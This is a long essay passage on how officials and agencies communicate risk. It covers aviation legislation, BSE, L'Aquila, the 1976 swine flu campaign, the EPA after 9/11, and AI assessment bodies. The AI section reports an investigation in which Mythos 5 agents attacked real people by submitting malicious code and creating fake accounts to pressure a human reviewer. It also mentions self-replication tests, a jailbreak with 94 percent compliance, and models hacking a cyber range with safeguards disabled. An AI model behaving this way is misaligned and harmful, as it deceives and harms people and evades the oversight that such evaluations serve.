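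The board also judged the two bills by different standards. Homendy supported the ROTOR Act, which dealt mainly with ADS-B and left most of the 50 recommendations for later, but she rejected the ALERT Act for not implementing all of them. Her best defence is that the senators had presented their bill as a first step, while the House leaders had advertised theirs as complete.

Within a month the House committees had met with the board several times and rewritten their bill with its help. On 25 March the NTSB announced in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would require actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations". In April the House passed the amended ALERT Act 396 to 10.

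The families were still unhappy. They wanted deadlines in the law itself, and they told CBS News that the bill relied on equipment that was not ready to install, so airlines would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to delay. Cruz and Cantwell also thought the bill's ADS-B In requirement was unclear. The board's carefully worded approval did not contradict the families, because the board had said that the required actions would be enough once someone completed them, and the families doubted that this would happen soon.

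Congress then left for its August recess without a final bill. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, urged members to settle their differences in time for a vote in September. Leaders of the transport committees in both chambers did not announce an agreement in principle until 17 November. It would require aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well, but it covered only civilian aircraft. Days later, the senator who chairs the aviation subcommittee said he would not be surprised if the bill slipped into 2027, as Daleo (2026) reported in *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*. Of the board's 50 recommendations, 47 remained open.

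### Who moved the bill

Homendy's influence is a matter of judgment, since no one can know how the dispute would have gone without her. The clearest sign of it is the rewriting of the ALERT Act. The bill's sponsors had tied its reputation to the board's recommendations, which gave the board's refusal unusual force. Sponsors who had made no such promise could have ignored her. But the House leaders had other reasons to compromise, since a majority of their colleagues had just voted for the rival bill and the families were condemning the ALERT Act.

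The families could say things an official could not. They told reporters that a requirement for ADS-B In was "non-negotiable", travelled to the Capitol for votes, and organised the event at which senators announced the November agreement. They also kept pressing after the board accepted the House bill. The November agreement appears to contain the clear requirement they and the two senators wanted, though its text was not yet public. Holding out may therefore have produced a stronger law than the House bill, but it may also have meant at least seven more months without a law.

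Cruz and Cantwell had powers that Homendy and the families lacked. They could introduce a bill, trade votes on the defence bill for a vote on their own, and refuse to take up the House's version. In January 2026 they tried to attach the ROTOR Act to a spending bill. The dispute set the Senate's transport committee against the Pentagon and its allies in the House, many of them Republicans like Cruz. It did not become a simple contest between Republicans and Democrats because Cruz and Cantwell came from different parties.

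The Pentagon had the most power to obstruct the legislation. It only had to withdraw its support a day before a vote that required a two-thirds majority. The military provisions were still unsettled at the beginning of December. Homendy could explain what would have prevented the crash, but legislators worried about military secrecy had their own experts to consult.

Homendy had quicker success outside Congress. In November the Army planned to resume helicopter training near the airport, possibly as early as 1 December. She and several senators objected, and the Army postponed the flights until at least January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The Army had not formally asked for the FAA permission it needed, so the flights might not have resumed in December even without the objections. Still, an official who wants to change a practice should first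 check whether somebody can change it without a law.

The episode did not obviously damage the board's working relationships. The House leaders whom Homendy had accused of misleading people accepted her staff's help within weeks. No one seems to have measured public opinion of her. People expect the board to make recommendations, and Homendy's were backed by 19,000 pages of published evidence, so she probably had more credibility than most officials. An agency head without that record, or without a legal duty to advocate, could copy the side-by-side comparison much more safely than the phrase "safety whitewash".

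### Warning labels on social media

In May 2023 US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy published an advisory which concluded that nobody could yet say social media was safe enough for children. The surgeon general has no power to order warning labels on social media, so in June 2024 Murthy used a New York Times article to ask Congress to require one. The label would say that social media is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents.

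Murthy's evidence was less settled than the board's. Homendy could point to one collision and show what would have prevented it. Murthy relied on studies that linked heavy use to anxiety and depression, but teenagers who are already troubled may also spend more time online as a result. In December 2023 a National Academies committee had found that the research did not show that social media causes health changes across the adolescent population. Murthy's proposed wording, "associated with", was accurate, but many parents would read it as "causes".

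He wrote that a label would not make social media safe by itself, and he asked for laws on data collection and on features that encourage excessive use. To show that a label might work, he cited the experience with tobacco and a survey in which 76 percent of Latino parents said a surgeon general's warning would lead them to limit or monitor their children's use. That figure may overstate what parents would do, since in the radon campaign far more people said they would test their homes than did.

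The proposal attracted support from both parties. In September 2024, 42 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to adopt it, and a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few months later. Murthy left office in January 2025, so he could not keep returning to the subject through each new draft, as Homendy did.

States moved faster, with Minnesota passing a label law in 2025 and California and New York following before the end of the year. California's version shows young users a warning when they first open a platform each day, and a longer one after three hours of use. Murthy's article gave legislators a simple idea to copy and a respected doctor to quote, but states were already interested in the problem. Shortly before the article appeared, Colorado's legislature had passed a law requiring notices to young users.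 A federal judge blocked that requirement in November 2025 because it probably violated the platforms' freedom of speech.

As that ruling shows, a government that compels a company to print a warning may have to defend the wording in court. The surgeon general's recommendation is not enough there, and lawyers will examine each study. An official who proposes a label should have the evidence reviewed and the wording tested on the public before asking a legislature to adopt it.

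## False reassurance, false alarm and pressure from superiors

A court can strike down a poorly supported warning label before it does much harm, but mistakes in other official statements are often discovered only after people have died. Inquiries and courts then work out what officials knew, what they said and who chose the wording.

### Mad cow disease

In November 1986, British government vets identified a new brain disease of cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), soon known as mad cow disease. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. In February 1989, a scientific working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the risk to people was remote, largely because scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, had never seemed to harm humans. It added that if it was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". That November the government banned cattle brains,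 spinal cords and some other organs from human food.

Ministers and officials mostly left Southwood's caveat out of what they told the public. In May 1990, vets found a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat. Within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer declared that everyone could eat British beef safely. The next chief medical officer gave a similar assurance in 1993. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of the fatal Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has killed about 180 people in Britain.

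The government later appointed the BSE Inquiry (2000), under the judge Lord Phillips, to examine its response up to that day. Phillips found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. They mainly worried that the public would overreact. But he judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed in 1996 and lost confidence in what the government told them about risk.

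The reassurance probably weakened the precautions too. Phillips found that the government did not tell even the people who carried out and enforced the precautions that BSE might endanger humans. Slaughterhouse workers who thought the organ ban was a formality had little reason to be thorough, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that others had passed as fit to eat. Many victims probably ate infected meat before the 1989 ban, so franker statements in the 1990s might not have saved them, but better enforcement could have reduced the danger to everyone else.

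The cat's illness should have prompted officials to reconsider the risk. It suggested that BSE could infect animals that scrapie did not, which weakened Southwood's main reason for optimism, though it did not prove that people could catch BSE. Yet official statements became firmer. An official who notices her agency sounding more confident as the evidence gets more worrying should ask why.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

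For months in early 2009, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. A local technician alarmed people with predictions based on radon measurements, a method that seismologists did not accept. Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national Civil Protection Department, sent the government's panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in the town on 31 March.

A swarm of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely over the next few days, though the chance usually stays below 1 percent. At the meeting, one seismologist said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had already told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and had agreed with the reporter that people could relax over a glass of wine. His explanation was wrong because small tremors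 release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake.

A magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in the early hours of 6 April. Many local people used to go outdoors after a tremor. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis had persuaded some of them to stay in bed that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

According to Eos, prosecutors in the case that followed accused six experts and De Bernardinis of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the town, and so contributing to 29 of the deaths. Some reports, such as Mackinnon (2014), wrongly described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012, a court in L'Aquila convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge wrote that they had taken an uncritical part in a "media operation"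 ordered by Bertolaso, Physics World reported.

Appeal judges acquitted the six experts in November 2014, calling the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious", according to Cartlidge's *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (2015). They cleared De Bernardinis over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, as reported in Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014), and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from INGV, the national earthquake institute. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015), so the only person finally held criminally responsible for the reassurance was the official who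 had given it on television.

In 2022, a civil court assigned the victims 30 percent of the blame for their deaths in one collapsed building, because they had not gone out into the street once the tremors began. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) describes a later civil ruling that refused compensation for the deaths of students on similar grounds. These rulings are hard to reconcile with the conviction of an official for persuading people that they could stay indoors.

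According to the draft minutes, Daniela Stati, the regional official responsible for civil protection, ended the commission's meeting by thanking the experts for statements that let her reassure people through the media. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the trial judge treated this as the best evidence of reassurance. Her thanks were a warning sign, though they do not show that the experts meant to reassure anyone. Any of the experts could have asked which statement she meant and told her that people who usually went outside after a tremor should keep doing so.

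### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, a soldier died of flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one scientists then thought had caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 recruits, but nobody found it spreading outside the base. Experts advising the government privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study that the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg wrote for a later health secretary.

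These odds disappeared as the advice moved up the government. In March, CDC director David Sencer wrote a memo that called a pandemic a strong possibility and recommended vaccinating the whole population. The health secretary then told the White House budget office that there was evidence a major epidemic *would* come that autumn, and that projections put deaths at a million. On 24 March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

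Vaccination began on 1 October, but the feared pandemic never came. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Researchers eventually counted 532 vaccinated people with the syndrome, about 30 of whom died. Some would have developed it anyway, and the researchers estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly under one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or very roughly 400 in all.

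Despite that outcome, making the vaccine was sensible given what officials knew in March. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed roughly 70,000 Americans, so even a 2 percent chance of another like it meant about 1,400 expected deaths. A vaccine would have prevented only some of these. To have it by the autumn, the government needed to order it in the spring.

Giving the vaccine to everyone was a separate decision, which could have waited. Some experts suggested storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Sencer's side answered that flu would spread faster than people could get the injection and develop immunity, which takes about two weeks. This was a serious argument in March, but by October the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, and the case for waiting was much stronger. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the time and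 for not preparing to reconsider. Sencer still defended the campaign 30 years later, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

The mistake in the decision therefore carried over into its presentation. Ford could hardly tell the public in March that the campaign would go ahead only if the virus returned, because his advisers had not recommended that plan. Once he had promised to vaccinate everyone, stopping would have looked like an admission of error. Officials also did too little to prepare people for bad news. Among tens of millions of vaccinated people, some will have heart attacks or nerve disease soon afterwards by coincidence, and the vaccine may also have a side effect too rare for trials to detect. In October, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Several states suspended vaccination, although investigators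 found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the deaths.

The early sign was that "possible" became "will" within a few days, without any new evidence. The experts could have prevented this by writing their odds in the memo, along with a date to review them.

### The air in New York

The collapse of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 covered Lower Manhattan in dust that contained asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. On 18 September the head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later compared this claim with the data and concluded in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) that the EPA could not have known her statement was true.

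On 18 September the EPA had many results for asbestos but few for other pollutants. The first air results for dioxin and PCBs, which are toxic chemicals, came on 28 September, and the first for fine particles came on 4 October. Laboratories could not analyse 24 of the 69 air samples collected for asbestos by 17 September because dust had clogged the filters. Over a quarter of the settled dust samples contained more than 1 percent asbestos. The EPA used 1 percent as its threshold for concern, but that was only the smallest amount the test could measure, so dust below it was not necessarily safe.

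EPA officials in New York told the inspector general that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos, in outdoor air, on healthy adults who did not work at the site. The press releases said that workers at the site should take precautions but generally omitted the other limits.

The White House had influenced these releases. On 12 September, senior EPA officials received an email instructing them to clear all media statements through the National Security Council. A member of the White House Council on Environmental Quality handled the clearance. The EPA drafted a release on 14 September and published it two days later, after making every change he had suggested.

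| Draft of 14 September | Release of 16 September |
|---|---|
| Recent dust samples from Water Street show higher levels of asbestos | Outdoor air meets workplace standards and is "not a cause for public concern" |
| Seven samples contain 2.1 to 3.3 percent asbestos, and the EPA counts 1 percent as asbestos-containing material | The same figures, now "small percentages" that are "slightly above" the threshold |
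| The samples raise concern for cleanup workers and for people returning to offices near Water Street on Monday | Nothing |
| No equivalent | The head of the federal workplace safety agency says it is safe to go back to work in the financial district |

The EPA's head of communications said that the White House official had also removed advice to have homes professionally cleaned. He discouraged her from mentioning the danger of dust particles to vulnerable people, on the grounds that health information should come from New York. The city told residents to clean with wet rags, mops and filtered vacuum cleaners, but most did not follow even that advice. Asbestos experts told the inspector general that professional cleaning was preferable, and that people who did their own cleaning should at least have worn respirators.

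Whitman may have been largely right about the outdoor air. A draft EPA study later concluded that after the first few days the air was unlikely to harm the general public. The site was much more dangerous. In early results from a study of rescue and recovery workers, 78 percent of those sampled had suffered lung ailments. The inspector general could not say how much harm the edited releases had done, because people also got information from the city, the newspapers and each other.

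The EPA's acting head objected that the report concentrated on press releases and neglected interviews, public meetings and the agency's website, which published the monitoring results. She added that coordinating with the White House was normal in a disaster. The inspector general agreed that there was no sign the EPA had hidden data. But few residents could have worked out from a table of asbestos readings that the agency's experts wanted them to hire a professional cleaner.

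National security and the wish to reopen Wall Street also influenced the releases, according to the EPA's chief of staff. Elected leaders may reasonably decide that a city should reopen despite some risk, but they should announce that as their own decision, not as a finding about the air. Nobody at the EPA would accept responsibility for the text. The chief of staff said that the agency and the White House owned it jointly, and the head of communications said of the 16 September release that she "did not feel like it was my press release". Before any announcement, an official can ask who will defend each sentence in public, and the statement is not ready if nobody who knows the data is willing to.

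### How much a superior may control

Superiors have legitimate reasons to see a statement before the public does. In *Political Control Over Public Communications by Government Scientists*, an essay published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, the physicist Lisa Randall and the law professor Cass Sunstein tried to define what else superiors may do. Sunstein took part in the Obama administration's debates on the subject as a White House official. In 2010, that administration forbade press officers to ask scientists to alter their findings, but it did not say whether press officers could stop a scientist from announcing them.

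Under Randall and Sunstein's proposal, political officials may demand advance notice of any finding that might affect policy. They may choose when to release it, but the delay must have a fixed limit except in the most unusual circumstances. They may suggest clearer wording, but scientists have the final say on the science, and officials may never order them to misreport it. Officials may ban a scientist from speaking if their reason is neutral, such as wanting her to spend her time on research. If the real reason is that her findings are politically awkward, the ban is presumptively as wrong as changing what she says.

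These rules would have helped in New York. The White House could have read the draft and published the workplace safety chief's opinion under his own name, but the EPA's scientists could have kept the sentence about people returning to their offices.

The rule on timing is less satisfactory, because a delay can suppress a warning as completely as a ban. The essay does not specify how long the limit should be. A month would be reasonable for a study of a chemical that causes cancer over decades. But in L'Aquila the earthquake came only six days after the meeting, and in New York the draft warning came on a Friday and concerned offices that would reopen on Monday. A short delay can also make a warning about policy useless. If a superior holds back radon measurements until the day after a legislature votes on radon tests, the people who needed them don't get them in time, even though nothing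 in them was altered.

The limit on how long a superior can delay a finding should depend on how soon people could use the information. If they need it today, the superior should be told but should not be able to delay it. In other cases, the finding should go out automatically at the deadline unless a named person objects in writing and gives a reason. The period should start when the scientists finish their work, because otherwise a superior could extend it indefinitely by calling the results preliminary.

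Two other parts of the proposal would still allow what happened in New York. The first lets superiors tell scientists not to give opinions on regulation or legislation. That is fair, but superiors could stretch the rule to cover practical advice, such as hiring a professional cleaner. Randall and Sunstein also accept that fear of an excessive public reaction could sometimes justify more political influence over content. British ministers sincerely feared such a reaction over beef. An exception for panic would need strict conditions, such as evidence that people are likely to panic and a public explanation afterwards.

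### When a superior blocks a warning

An official whose warning is blocked should first find out why, because her superior may have spotted an error or a military secret in it. If the reason is political, it usually makes sense to start with the options that do the least damage to her working relationships.

The first is written dissent. The official can send her superior a short memo with the evidence, the text she wants to publish, who could be hurt by waiting, and the date by which those people need to know. She should ask for a written answer. Some superiors will give way, since few people want their name on a refusal that investigators may later read. The EPA's inspector general found few written records of how the agency had prepared its releases, which made it harder to establish who was responsible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with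 a decision, and agencies without one can create one. The official can also refuse to have her name on a statement she thinks is misleading.

Her next option is to publish on a fixed schedule, but only if she arranged one before the dispute. The US government publishes its unemployment figures on dates announced long in advance, and the White House sees them shortly beforehand but cannot withhold bad ones. An agency that publishes its test results every quarter can include an awkward one without asking special permission. A superior can still stop the whole series, as happened at CAISSI, but outsiders will notice. In January 2025, a freeze on communications by US health agencies interrupted the CDC's weekly disease report for the first time in more than 60 years, and the press reported it almost immediately. A schedule is too slow for a sudden danger, so the agency also needs an agreed rule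 for urgent releases.

If her superior still refuses, she can go to the inspector general, who can question staff and collect documents without the agency head's approval. American law protects most federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This route is better for exposing a pattern than for getting a warning out in time. Tinsley, the inspector general who led the New York review, says in *Press Statement* that her office began it early in 2002 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The report came out in August 2003, almost two years after the World Trade Center collapsed. The White House council's officials had declined to meet the investigators. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

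The legislature can act faster. US law protects the right of federal employees to give information to Congress, and a committee can call a witness within days. In 1989, the White House budget office changed the written testimony of James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, to cast doubt on his conclusions. Hansen told Senator Al Gore beforehand, Gore asked about the change at the hearing, and Hansen said the added words were not his. An official should describe the danger and what her superiors removed, without arguing for a particular law. She can give secret information only to a committee with clearance to receive it. British civil servants have less freedom before a committee, but they can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission if someone asks them to mislead the public.

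Resignation comes last because she can do it only once, and she loses her access to the evidence and her influence over the next decision. Her replacement may also be more compliant. She should resign if staying would mean putting her name to a statement she believes will get people hurt, or if every other route has failed and the danger is serious. Her letter should say exactly what her superiors blocked, as far as the law allows, because a general complaint about "interference" gives legislators nothing to investigate. In August 2025, several senior CDC officials resigned after the White House dismissed the agency's director, Susan Monarez. Within three weeks, Monarez and one of those officials testified to a Senate committee. Monarez said the health secretary had pressed her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which he denied.

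These steps can overlap when time is short. For example, an official might learn on Friday that her superior has cut the warning about contaminated offices that people will return to on Monday. She can send her memo that afternoon and call the inspector general and a committee's staff that evening.

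## How bodies that assess frontier AI communicate

An assessment body's superiors can also tell it to stop publishing its assessments, as the White House did in June 2026 with the American body that tests frontier AI. Its British counterpart still publishes, and two international panels summarise the evidence for governments. None of these bodies can order a company to change or withhold a model, so their influence depends on what they tell people and whether people believe it.

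### The AI Security Institute

When the British government founded AISI in November 2023, it gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that AISI would test models, do research, and share its findings with policymakers, companies, other countries and the public where it could do so safely. It would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

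The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the job of explaining risk, but mainly to governments rather than the public. Its website describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are more worrying than the published ones.

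The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public overview, the Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drawing on two years of testing. The government gave its reasons for publishing in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It wanted to be more transparent, improve public understanding, and "cut through hype and misinformation", which are aims of public education. It also wanted to show the public visible proof of its commitment to responsible AI, which is closer to publicity for itself. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government went further, boasting that AISI had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body and promising that AI would help with cleaner energy and better public services.

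The findings themselves are more sober. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves without permission. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. AISI also corrected the mistake a worried reader is most likely to make, by adding that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in the real world.

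AISI gave these results for "the five top-performing frontier models" without naming them. According to AI CERTs, a training company, the report covered about 30 models anonymously. Anonymity suits a report about trends, and it may make companies more willing to cooperate. But a hospital choosing a chatbot can't tell from the report which one to avoid, and a company with weak safeguards avoids embarrassment.

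When AISI studies particular models, it does name them, even if the result is awkward for a company it depends on. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test, though nobody was harmed. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, describes how agents running on the model submitted malicious code to a software project and then created fake accounts to pressure a human to approve it.

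AISI investigated and published the results in October under its researchers' own names. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even when, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that the attack would hurt real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Anthropic replied that its systems would have flagged the attack immediately, but agreed that the behaviour was important to study.

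The researchers also recommended that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning describes its victims as simulated. This is advice to other specialists about how to interpret a test, so it stays within the work of measuring risk, whereas a call for a law against releasing such models would have gone beyond it.

### One test result and three speakers

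On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The designers had not planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI published a long list of caveats. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. A built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A fault in the network's router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

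But AISI also wrote that readers should treat its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since they might do more with a bigger budget, better tools or a human guiding them. But it is wrong about the danger to a particular company, because the router fault and the missing defenders made the attack easier. Someone who reads only that phrase could easily think it refers to that danger.

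Newspapers will also choose the most striking number. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The median run took 15.4 hours, so the five-hour figure presumably came from an unusually fast run.

AISI left the practical advice to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on protecting computer networks. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and keep tested backups. Haigh admitted that only the urgency of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

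The prime minister, Andy Burnham, dealt with the politics. On 30 November he said that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. He promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies next year, and hoped for a global agreement. The same day, the AI Security Institute published a letter to him from its two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). His office also published it. Writing to an elected superior leaves policy decisions to him, and publishing the letter lets everyone else see what his officials told him.

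Britain could divide the work like this because another agency is responsible for giving security advice and the prime minister was willing to speak.

### CAISSI and its superiors

CAISSI's best-known publication came out in September 2025, when the center was still called CAISI. Its staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Politicians had chosen the subject, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

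Some of the findings were clear and useful. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The announcement also said that agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to obey an attacker who tried to hijack them, without giving the underlying rates. It said DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but gave the price of only one American model as support.

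In the second paragraph of NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A cabinet member is entitled to recommend American products, but his verdict appeared in the agency's own announcement, before the detailed results, and it covered all foreign AI although the agency had tested models from one Chinese company. A buyer in Brazil or India would have had some trouble separating the agency's findings from the promotion of American products.

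In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that two Chinese models, one of them DeepSeek's, did about as well in hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested newer models than CAISI had and used different tests, so the two results don't contradict each other. Reporting the gap in months is useful both to people who worry about Chinese competition and to people who worry about hackers, without AISI having to declare a winner.

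CAISI's work became less visible to the public in 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was gone from the department's website within a week. In June several officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. CAISI kept testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

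The officials' concern about security gave them a reason to withhold methods, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, but not to withhold every result. The administration has also kept its procedure for testing new models secret. It finalised the procedure in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore don't know how a model performed or what the tests required.

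CAISSI has hardly had a leader who could object. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs the office above CAISSI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser.

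Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) feared that politicians would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

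The second argument deserves some weight, because independence had not brought CAISSI much influence. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's most powerful models days before the government forced the company to withdraw them in June, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to CAISSI. Better access to the White House might give its private advice more influence. But if the White House ignores or distorts that advice, the public won't find out unless CAISSI also publishes.

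### Two panels of scientists

The International AI Safety Report began at the same 2023 summit as AISI. Governments there agreed to commission a summary of existing research on advanced AI, and Britain chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, with advice from representatives of the participating countries. The UK government specified from the start that the report would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

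Bengio himself has publicly supported specific policies. In August 2024, while he was chair, he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans. The governor vetoed it. In October 2025, Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The report endorses neither proposal. When he launched the 2026 edition, he told a reporter which of his views he held as a researcher rather than as chair.

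That label is honest, but readers may still wonder whether a chair who wants a ban also interprets the evidence more pessimistically. The report's best protection is that many academics write it and governments with quite different policies comment on it. Bengio's views were also public when he was appointed. In March 2023, before the summit, he had signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. If people mostly punish speakers for doing something unexpected, as the experiments suggest, his advocacy should hurt the report's credibility less than a sudden conversion would have. It probably still drives away some readers who oppose regulation.

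The report is also less separate from AISI than it looks. AISI houses the staff who support the report's chair, Bengio, and in mid-2026 it listed him on its advisory board. These ties are public, but they mean that AISI and the report are not two wholly independent sources when they agree.

The United Nations set up a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or institution. Each year they must write a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is close to the climate panel's rule. They present it to a separate meeting where governments discuss what to do, which keeps risk assessment apart from risk management. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Having two makes the public less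 likely to treat either one's opinions as the panel's.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano was head of safety at CAISSI from 2024 to 2026. Before that, at OpenAI, he helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, the charity that controls the company, and used the announcement to warn the public.

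In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He explained in a footnote that these numbers were his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take coordination within and between countries. He wrote that joining the board was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

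Christiano did not leave the government completely. The OpenAI Foundation said he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISSI and would stay out of all of CAISSI's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. In November, Rob Wiblin still called him an adviser there when introducing a series of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026). Christiano therefore still held a public office when he spoke, though he had left an earlier one.

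As a risk statement, the announcement was better than most because it gave a number and a time frame, and explained how imprecise the estimate was. But Christiano had spent two years around government tests that the public has never seen, so readers may suspect that he knows something they don't. He cited public evidence about recent incidents, but did not say whether unpublished tests had affected his estimate. Any former official who issues a warning should say whether unpublished evidence influenced it, even if she can reveal nothing else.

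Some people also doubted that Christiano could speak freely in his new position. On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, argued that he had in effect committed himself not to discuss AI companies honestly. That is hard to accept in full given what he said in a podcast interview in November. He said that AI developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms because their security was too weak to prevent theft, and that unsophisticated intruders had recently been in the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he did not reveal what anyone at the companies thought of a pause, and a board member hears many things that he can't repeat.

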